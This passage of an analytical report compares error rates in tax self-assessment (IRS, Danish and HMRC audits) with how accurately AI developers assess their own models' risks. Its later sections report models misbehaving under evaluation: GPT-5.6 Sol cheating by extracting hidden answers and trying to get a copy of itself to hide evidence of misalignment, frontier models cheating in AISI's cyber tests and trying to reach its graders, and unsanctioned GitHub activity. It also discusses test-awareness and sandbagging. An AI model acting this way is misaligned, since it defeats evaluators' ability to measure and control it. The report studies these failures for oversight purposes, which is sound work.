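| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions, social security benefits | $22 billion | 6% |
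| Some | Partnership income, capital gains | $71 billion | 19% |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | $179 billion | 47% |

Most of the remaining quarter comes from tax credits and deductions. Sole proprietors outside farming account for $117 billion, thirteen times as much as all wage earners.

The 1%, 6% and 55% rates also appear in the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023), but both editions use the same audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, so the repetition does not confirm them.

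The IRS calculates the 55% by dividing the misreported amount by the income that people should have reported, which for a business is its profit. The figure therefore doesn't mean that sole proprietors hide more than half of what customers pay them. Suppose a plumber takes in $200,000 in fees and has $150,000 in costs, so her profit is $50,000. If she leaves out $20,000 of fees, she has hidden 10% of her fees but 40% of her profit.

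The IRS also subtracts overstatements from understatements before it calculates these rates. If one landlord declares $1,000 too much and another $1,000 too little, the two errors cancel out. The gross understatement rate in each group is therefore at least as high as the published rate.

The difference between 1% and 55% probably has several causes. An employee knows that the IRS can check her reported wages against her employer's figure. Reporting wages is also easier, since an employee copies one number from a form, while a shopkeeper has to keep records all year and decide which costs are deductible. And people who are more willing to cheat may be more likely to work for themselves. The American figures alone cannot show how much each cause contributes.

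### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual income tax filers. Half of them, chosen at random, received a thorough audit, and the other half deliberately received none. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves got a letter threatening an audit, so that the researchers could study how enforcement changes later behaviour.

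The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income in Denmark. By these figures, Danes evade tax on about 2% of their income (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%), and nearly nine tenths of this evasion comes from the 5% that only the taxpayer reports.

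Kleven and colleagues conclude that most people comply because they can't easily cheat. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the NBER, which issued the working paper, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to "any moral reluctance to cheat". The data support this conclusion. If Danes paid mainly because they were honest, they should also be fairly honest about income the authorities cannot see, but the 37% evasion rate for that income is not low.

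The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting. Wages always come with a report and the takings of a market stall usually don't, so the comparison between 0.3% and 37% is open to the same objections as the American one. The self-employed may differ from employees in character, and their income is harder to calculate. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold is a lot for those two factors to explain, and opportunity seems the most likely main cause.

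An independent report also covers only what the third party knows and is willing to pass on. If an employer pays part of a worker's wages in cash, off the books, the official form will omit that cash and will match a tax return that omits it too.

### Random enquiries into British tax returns

Most British employees pay income tax through their employer and never file a return. Self Assessment returns come mainly from the self-employed, landlords and others whose tax isn't settled through payroll. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, opens enquiries into a random sample of these returns each year.

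For the tax year 2020–21, the enquiries found that 30% of returns understated the tax due, up from around 23% in each of the four previous years, according to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024). The rate was 39% for businesses (the self-employed and partnerships with up to four partners) and 24% for trusts and individuals without business income.

Most of that increase came from returns that understated tax by less than £500. Their share rose from 9% to 14% in a single year, while the share with larger understatements rose only from about 14% to 16%. The total increase alone could therefore make the change look more serious than it was.

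As with the chemical dossiers, the result depends on what the checker counts. Almost a quarter of the non-business returns were wrong in 2020–21, but HMRC estimates that this group failed to pay only 4.7% of the tax it owed in 2022–23. For businesses, the share was 24.3%. Money Age's *33% of self-assessment taxpayers under-pay, costing Treasury £8bn per year* reports research by the economist Arun Advani, which found that a third of Self Assessment taxpayers underpaid. It attributed half the loss, £4 billion, to 2% of all Self Assessment taxpayers, about 200,000 people who underpaid by an average of £20,000 each.

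When losses are this concentrated, small samples give uncertain totals. A random sample of 1,000 returns would contain only about 20 of Advani's large underpayers, and a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably. HMRC's estimate of the corporation tax lost from small companies, for example, is based on 337 random audits and ranges from £9 billion to £23 billion, according to *Not just vape shops*, an analysis by TaxWatch, which scrutinises the British tax system.

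HMRC also revises its figures heavily as more enquiries finish and its methods change. In 2024 it estimated that 4.8% of all tax due for 2022–23 was unpaid. It raised the estimate to 5.7% in 2025 and to 6.6% in 2026, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). Anyone who compared the first estimate with an earlier year's might have seen an improvement in compliance that disappeared in later estimates. HMRC recommends using the estimates mainly "as a long-term indicator of compliance", according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), a report by the accountancy body ICAEW.

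The newest edition suggests that self-employed people have become less accurate. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* reports that the share of business Self Assessment tax that goes missing has risen from 24% in 2018–19 to 29%.

### What random audits miss

Auditing a random sample of tax returns, however carefully, cannot detect people or companies that never filed one. HMRC has a separate estimate for "ghosts", people who declare none of their income, and rates its uncertainty as "very high". The IRS looks for individual non-filers using income reported by employers and banks, but it has no reliable way to estimate how much tax corporations avoid by never filing.

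Random samples also contain few very rich people. The IRS warns that its sample of taxpayers who report incomes of $5 million or more is small. If a few such taxpayers hide very large sums, the sample may well miss them all, and the estimate will then be too low.

Income that examiners miss even when they audit the right return is a harder problem. American partnerships, for example, generally pay no income tax. Their profits "flow through" to the partners, who declare their shares on their own returns. A partner's return may match the partnership's statement even though the partnership understated its profit. To discover that, the examiner would have to audit the partnership, and perhaps other partnerships that own it. Money in an undeclared foreign account is also hard to trace from a domestic return.

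*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), by John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues, compared the IRS's random audits with data from targeted enforcement. It found that the random audits had missed most evasion through offshore accounts and flow-through businesses, both of which rich people use far more than others do. After correcting for the missed evasion, the researchers estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% came from sophisticated evasion that the random audits had not detected.

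They also suggest that this evasion is concentrated at the top because hiding income well has a fixed cost, such as paying lawyers to set up a chain of companies. That cost is worth paying only for someone with a lot to hide. The IRS also audits high earners relatively often, which gives them another reason to pay it, so the taxpayers with the most reason to expect an audit are also the best prepared for one.

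Comparisons between groups can therefore be wrong. A random audit fairly estimates how often examiners would find errors in each group, but the true error rates may rank the groups differently, because a group that hides its income well can look more honest than one that hides it badly.

### The correction for undetected income

The IRS estimates how much income its examiners miss using a technique called detection controlled estimation, which compares examiners with one another. Suppose two examiners audit similar returns, and one finds an average of $6,000 in unreported income while the other finds $2,000. The second examiner probably missed an average of about $4,000 per return. A statistical model makes this comparison across many examiners and returns to estimate how much income each audit missed, and the IRS adds that amount to what the examiner found.

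With the correction, the final estimates for individual income tax are two to four times as high as those based only on what examiners found. Between half and three quarters of the estimated understatement is therefore income that no examiner in the sample identified.

This makes the American 55% hard to compare with the Danish 37%, which comes from what auditors found. Suppose an American business owner declares $45 of every $100 of profit, which is a misreporting rate of 55%. An examiner who discovers half of the missing $55 will think the true profit is $72.50 and put the rate at 38%. One who discovers a quarter will put it at 23%. The true misreporting rates of the two countries' self-employed may therefore be closer than the published rates suggest, and the Danish rate may even be higher.

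Some critics think the corrected estimates are still too low. The model depends heavily on what the best examiners can detect, and the IRS concedes that even they may not consistently find income in complex partnerships or offshore accounts. It also acknowledges that the technique could underestimate evasion by the rich if the amounts they hide vary more widely than those hidden by others. According to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the Treasury's inspector general for tax concluded after an audit that the IRS was probably missing some unpaid tax, largely because of its methodology. In *Tax Gap*, GAO recommended that the IRS analyse the root causes of the noncompliance its examiners fail to detect.

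The best-known dispute began in 2021, when Charles Rettig, then head of the IRS, suggested that the true gap could reach $1 trillion a year if it included newer and harder-to-detect income, such as cryptocurrency gains, foreign income and business income improperly passed through to individuals. CRFB's *Understanding the Tax Gap*, a primer by a budget think tank, repeats the figure. NTUF, the research arm of a taxpayers' lobby, objected that Rettig had called it his "personal opinion" and that the IRS had no official estimate that high. The agency's latest net figure at the time was $381 billion. NTUF is right that the $1 trillion figure was not an official estimate, but that does not show the official estimate was complete.

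The method could also overstate some errors. The IRS assumes that examiners never propose too large an adjustment, even when the taxpayer did not respond to the audit. But taxpayers can appeal or go to court, and the final bill may be smaller, particularly for large corporations and people with high incomes. If an adjustment is too large, applying a multiplier to it would increase the overstatement.

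Readers can't judge from the published figures how much any of this matters, because the IRS reports no standard errors for the tax gap. IRS (2022) explains that this is because the estimate combines several methods. The $696 billion is therefore published without a range, although the range would probably be wide. Dropping the correction would not make the estimate safer, because that would mean assuming that examiners find everything, and the differences between examiners show that they don't.

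### Honest mistakes and evasion

An audit can show that a return is wrong without showing why. A parent who claims a tax credit for a child who doesn't qualify may have misunderstood the rules or may have lied, and the return looks the same either way. To establish intent, an examiner needs other evidence, such as a second set of accounts, forged invoices or a bank account that the taxpayer denied having.

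HMRC estimates that failure to take reasonable care accounted for 35% of the tax gap in 2024–25, error for 16% and evasion for 12%. On these figures, carelessness and error together cost about four times as much as evasion. Evasion's true share is probably higher, because people caught leaving out income have good reason to plead carelessness, and HMRC never questions the evaders it doesn't catch.

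American estimates of deliberate tax cheating are very uncertain. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss to fraud, which it defines as wilful misrepresentation, at between $116 billion and $304 billion, or roughly 2% to 6% of all tax owed. GAO had to simulate much of this, using assumptions about fraud that a court or similar body had established, potential fraud that the IRS had detected, and potential fraud that nobody had detected.

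GAO's range and the $696 billion gap cover different things, so dividing one by the other, which gives 17% to 44%, tells us little about how much of the gap is fraud. GAO's range includes tax evasion in the shadow economy, meaning activity that people deliberately hide from the government, while the IRS leaves illegal activities largely out of its estimate.

In the IRS's audits, taxpayers on the whole declare too little income and claim too much in deductions and credits. If their mistakes were only random, they would overstate their income about as often as they understated it. The pattern suggests that self-interest plays a part, though it doesn't prove that most of them lied. People may forget a payment they received more easily than a cost they could deduct, and someone who gets an unexpectedly low tax bill is less likely to recheck the sums.

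A tax authority can measure how much tax people understate without knowing whether they meant to. It does need to know this when deciding how heavily to penalise someone, or whether clearer forms would do more good than more audits.

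## What is known about the accuracy of AI developers' self-assessments

Nobody appears to have published a random audit of AI developers' self-assessments, so their error rate is unknown. The evidence consists of a few studies of how organisations apply AI laws, tests that outsiders ran on finished models, reviews of developers' reasoning, and failures that emerged later.

A retest can show that one claim about one model was wrong, but not how common such errors are, because the models aren't chosen at random. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. The developer cooperated in 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer that expects to do badly can decline to cooperate, so the companies on METR's list may assess their own models more accurately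 than the rest of the industry does. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

### Deciding whether an AI law applies

The AI Act's rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so checkers have no registered exemptions to sample yet. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 company AI systems under the draft Act. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators have since rewritten the classification rules, so these percentages no longer apply, and they never measured how often providers misclassify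 their systems. But if trained readers of the law were unsure about 40% of the systems, many providers will be unsure too.

New York City has more practical experience. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. These employers use AI rather than develop it, but they too decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

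That decision depends mainly on whether the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, an element listed in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). An employer whose recruiters see a software score alongside the CV can conclude that the score does not "substantially" assist them. It then publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that is breaking the law or one that has no such tool.

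About ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found published audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18, or about 5%. The researchers did not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether their tools are covered. They called this situation "null compliance". In the terms used for the chemical dossiers, nearly all the cases were undetermined.

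The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, then examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had also reviewed and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

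The 17 instances among 32 companies do not establish a failure rate of 53%, because one company can account for several instances, the auditors described them only as potential violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical of New York employers. The comparison between the city and the auditors is more reliable, because both looked at the same companies. The city found about one problem for every 17 that the auditors found. The German chemical assessors also found a higher failure rate when they went beyond their first screening, although it only tripled.

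The city had received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Job applicants rarely know which software ranked them, so it is hard for them to report an employer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't apply. The city has agreed to adopt most of the state audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

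### Retests of developers' capability claims

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's capability claims by testing the model themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

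CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two assessments differed mainly because they used different tests. Like DeepSeek, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on well-known public benchmarks. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its score without making it more capable. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its own selection before it saw the results.

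CAISI found a similar pattern in Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company released in June 2026. Z.ai described the model as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the first claim probably right, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores, in science and mathematics.

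In both cases the developer made its model look more capable than CAISI found it to be. This would overstate the model's risk, and it suits a product announcement, where a company wants its model to look strong. But when the same company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, it gains from a low estimate of the danger. Exaggeration in marketing is therefore weak evidence of which way the company would err in a safety determination.

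Z.ai's omissions matter more for safety. It reported no benchmark results for cyber capability, resistance to attackers who try to hijack the model when it works as an agent, or safeguards against misuse. Verifying only Z.ai's claims would therefore have missed all three areas. CAISI tested them and found that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release. The model never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It did better on hijacking, where none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

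A retest can be inconclusive, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

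| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, partly because other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, showed nothing far beyond existing models. OpenAI also states in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model does not reach "High", a lower threshold. METR's conclusion about "Critical" does not confirm this stronger claim.

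OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. An earlier evaluation, in which METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, required the same kind of approval. A series of published agreements would be more convincing if the developers could not have blocked the publication of a disagreement.

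Other retests measure a model's capability without testing whether the developer classified its risk correctly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. To judge OpenAI's classification of the model from these results, an evaluator would need to know what success rate on such tasks corresponds to OpenAI's threshold.

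### Tests that understate what a model can do

The clearest known case of understated capability concerns Meta. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports that other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber evaluations with better elicitation. On one set of tests, the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but the tests it relied on could not have supported it.

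Stein-Perlman also compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman says there may be a good reason for the gap but thinks Anthropic should have explained it. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research evaluation rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

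Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the public reports contain too little detail for a systematic analysis. The examples show that leading companies have made large errors of this kind, but they cannot support his broader claim that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively" below the true ones, at least not for every company and test.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and policymakers who use lower-budget evaluations may underestimate models' cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

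Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 may have understated the model's ability on one biological design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens, worth about $50 at the list price of a comparable Claude model. An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The reviewers suspect that a larger token allowance would have raised the model's score, but nobody has published a rerun that would settle the question.

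Outside testers can underestimate models too, especially when they have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a hurried tester and the developer both find no dangerous capability, they may both have missed one.

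### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Unlike a chemical or a tax return, an AI model can react to being checked. It may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It may also perform below its ability without disclosing it. Either would make a self-assessment too favourable even if the developer ran every test honestly.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such reasoning does not show that the model deliberately underperformed. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 and judged it unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It used another AI system to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of underperformance. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, which increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.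 Such an outside check therefore depends partly on statements from the company it is checking, and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Britain's AISI found that every frontier model it examined had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. When a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, one model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring may have missed some attempts.

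A developer could score cheating in a way that makes its model look safer. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 cyber tasks properly and gets the answers to another 30 by breaking into the grading system. Counting the second group as failures gives a score of 30%. This score fairly measures how well the model does the assigned tasks, but it omits the cyber skill the model used to break into the grading system. To judge how dangerous the model is, a checker would need to know both how many tasks it solved properly and how many answers it got by breaking in.

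### Conclusions that the published evidence does not support

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is among the most detailed public checks of a single conclusion in a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

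Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, yet Anthropic used the answers to argue that the risk was very low.

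Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher estimate. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought this could introduce bias, because Anthropic had followed up only on the worrying answers, and employees may feel pressure to be reassuring in a conversation. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR considered the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

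METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dangerously. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher does not rule that out.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist at the model's release, when a determination has to be right. By the time METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the assessment nor the review covered.

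Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it requested no redactions. It has also done better in other assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear in another Anthropic report, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers.

The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly thought Anthropic was probably right that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. But they noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers used only public evidence, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not whether the experts were right.

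Stein-Perlman found weaker arguments in the 2025 reports. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. The company still placed the model below its "High" threshold, without explaining how these results fit that conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than its predecessor in three simulated networks, but gave no scores.

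A gap in a developer's explanation does not prove that its determination was wrong. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds, arguing that short tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as long-term memory, so a high score may mean little in practice. Another commenter disagreed about cyber capability, reporting that Claude Sonnet 4 had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities that were being disclosed. No developer replied in that discussion.

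Experts also disagree about how to interpret biological results. Some safety assessments assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. Brent and McKelvey dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue that assessments built on this assumption and on inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. One case involving explosives is limited evidence about pathogens, but if they are right, a developer could measure its model's knowledge accurately and still understate the risk.

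Developers also base their risk assessments on comparisons with earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic supports its assessment by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This saves work, but if the assessment of Fable 5 was too favourable, the one for Opus 5 may inherit the error. A new model can also be better at one dangerous skill without being more capable overall.

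### Missing results and missing context

Some developers have published too little for anyone to check their assessments. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results, and Amazon reported limited adversarial testing of its Nova models, also without sharing results. In June 2025 he found no sign that any company besides Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had run dangerous-capability evaluations. A large developer that does not describe its testing may now be breaking California law.

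Any study of the accuracy of published model reports leaves out the companies that publish nothing. The developers that publish the most also give critics the most to examine, which is one reason Anthropic appears so often in the evidence. Its many documented weaknesses do not show that it assesses its models less accurately than a company that discloses less.

The reports that do appear often lack basic details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with a reporting standard called STREAM and found areas where developers still disclosed little. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most did not describe the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or how much access they had to the model. Readers who don't know how much access an evaluator had can't tell whether an evaluator who found nothing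 had looked thoroughly.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### What came to light after an assessment

That August report included a serious correction. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, separate filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

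The figure of 133 million counts all exchanges, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons, and the lapse does not by itself show that anyone misused the models. It does show that a developer can correctly see the need for a safeguard and still be mistaken for eleven months about where it is working. Testing the model would not have revealed the problem, because finding it required access to the company's systems to check which traffic passed through the filters. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't know how many similar failures other developers have found and kept private.

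In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". The company had developed more capable models in the meantime, so the change doesn't prove that the February estimate was wrong. To check that estimate, one would need to know whether Anthropic had reassessed the old models or only added new ones to the assessment.

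OpenAI has also disclosed misbehaviour by its own models. It told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR found the disclosures reassuring in one respect, because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company was willing to share its findings.

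Incident counts are hard to use as a measure of accuracy because a fall in reported incidents could mean that the models behave better, that they hide their behaviour better, or that the company looks less carefully. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell the three explanations apart by testing a model before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

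A model also surprised outside testers at AISI when it engaged in unsanctioned activity on GitHub, a platform for software developers, during a cyber evaluation. AISI described this as the clearest real-world sign of risks from autonomy and deception that it had seen without specific prompting. AISI had given the model internet access and deliberately switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, so the released version might not behave the same way. But the episode suggests that a developer who tests a model only with its safeguards on could miss what the underlying model will do.

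### Errors towards caution

Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards than their evidence requires. In its system card, OpenAI says it is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol and the cheapest and fastest, Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it concluded that the model might have dangerous biological capabilities, although it had not shown that the model did. It now treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

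Developers' decisions to apply safeguards as a precaution are hard to score as right or wrong. A developer that writes "we cannot rule this out" is making a claim about its evidence, which is correct if the evidence is inconclusive, even if the model later proves harmless. Any error would be in the level of risk that the safeguards imply. Counting every precautionary decision as an overstatement of risk would penalise developers for admitting uncertainty.

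Nobody has estimated how often developers' precautionary safeguards turn out to be unnecessary. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for a long experiment to test whether it needed them, and a regulator has little reason to demand one. Critics also look for cases where developers understated risk, so the known errors will tend to be of that kind.

When a developer assumes as a precaution that a model has crossed one threshold, the difficult decision also moves to the next. Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 can help a novice make a known weapon, so its assessment focuses on whether the model could replace leading experts in making a new one. Few people are qualified to judge that, which is why much of the determination depends on a small panel.

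## Which lessons from chemicals and tax apply to AI developers

Self-assessment in chemicals and tax is a better guide to why AI developers might misjudge their own models than to how often they do, which nobody has measured. Five causes of misreporting stand out in these older systems, and all five apply at least partly to AI developers.

| Cause of misreporting | Does it hold for AI developers? | Main evidence |
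|---|---|---|
| The assessor gains from a low rating | Yes for determinations, less so for general talk about AI | A developer above a threshold has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a release |
| The assessor substitutes weak evidence for a required test | Yes, though few rules require a particular test | Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees once its autonomy tests had become too easy |
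| The assessor works under vague rules | Yes, probably more than in chemicals or tax | Developers write their own thresholds, in terms such as "meaningful uplift" |
| The assessor faces no independent report | Mostly | Outsiders can test released models but seldom see internal results |
| The assessor expects no check | Yes for small providers, partly for the largest developers | None of the three American state laws requires an outside audit before 2028 |

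### Who gains from a low rating

A plumber who hides some of her fees from the tax authority keeps the money herself, but at an AI company, the people who test a model are often not the people who most want to launch it. Brundage and colleagues therefore worry about pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date.

Some commentators suspect that companies instead exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products sound powerful, distract from present harms or get smaller rivals banned. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that independent researchers share their concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human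 extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Alexander's case is stronger, but this dispute concerns general warnings about AI. A company can sincerely warn that future systems might be catastrophic and still gain from finding that the model it wants to release next week is below the threshold.

### Substitute evidence and vague rules

Chemical companies often relied on substitute data or a waiver, and AI developers do something similar. Anthropic, for example, supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which a toxicologist would call a read-across.

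An AI benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly all the questions right, a problem that chemical companies don't have with a 90-day rat study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's rule for this, which is to use a benchmark as an early indicator of dangerous capability only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. When a developer runs out of hard tests, it has to rely on surveys, trend lines and expert opinion.

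Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that replaces a required study with other evidence is replacing a specified study, so an assessor can see what is missing. AI laws mostly let developers choose their own tests, so an assessor often has no standard test to compare them with.

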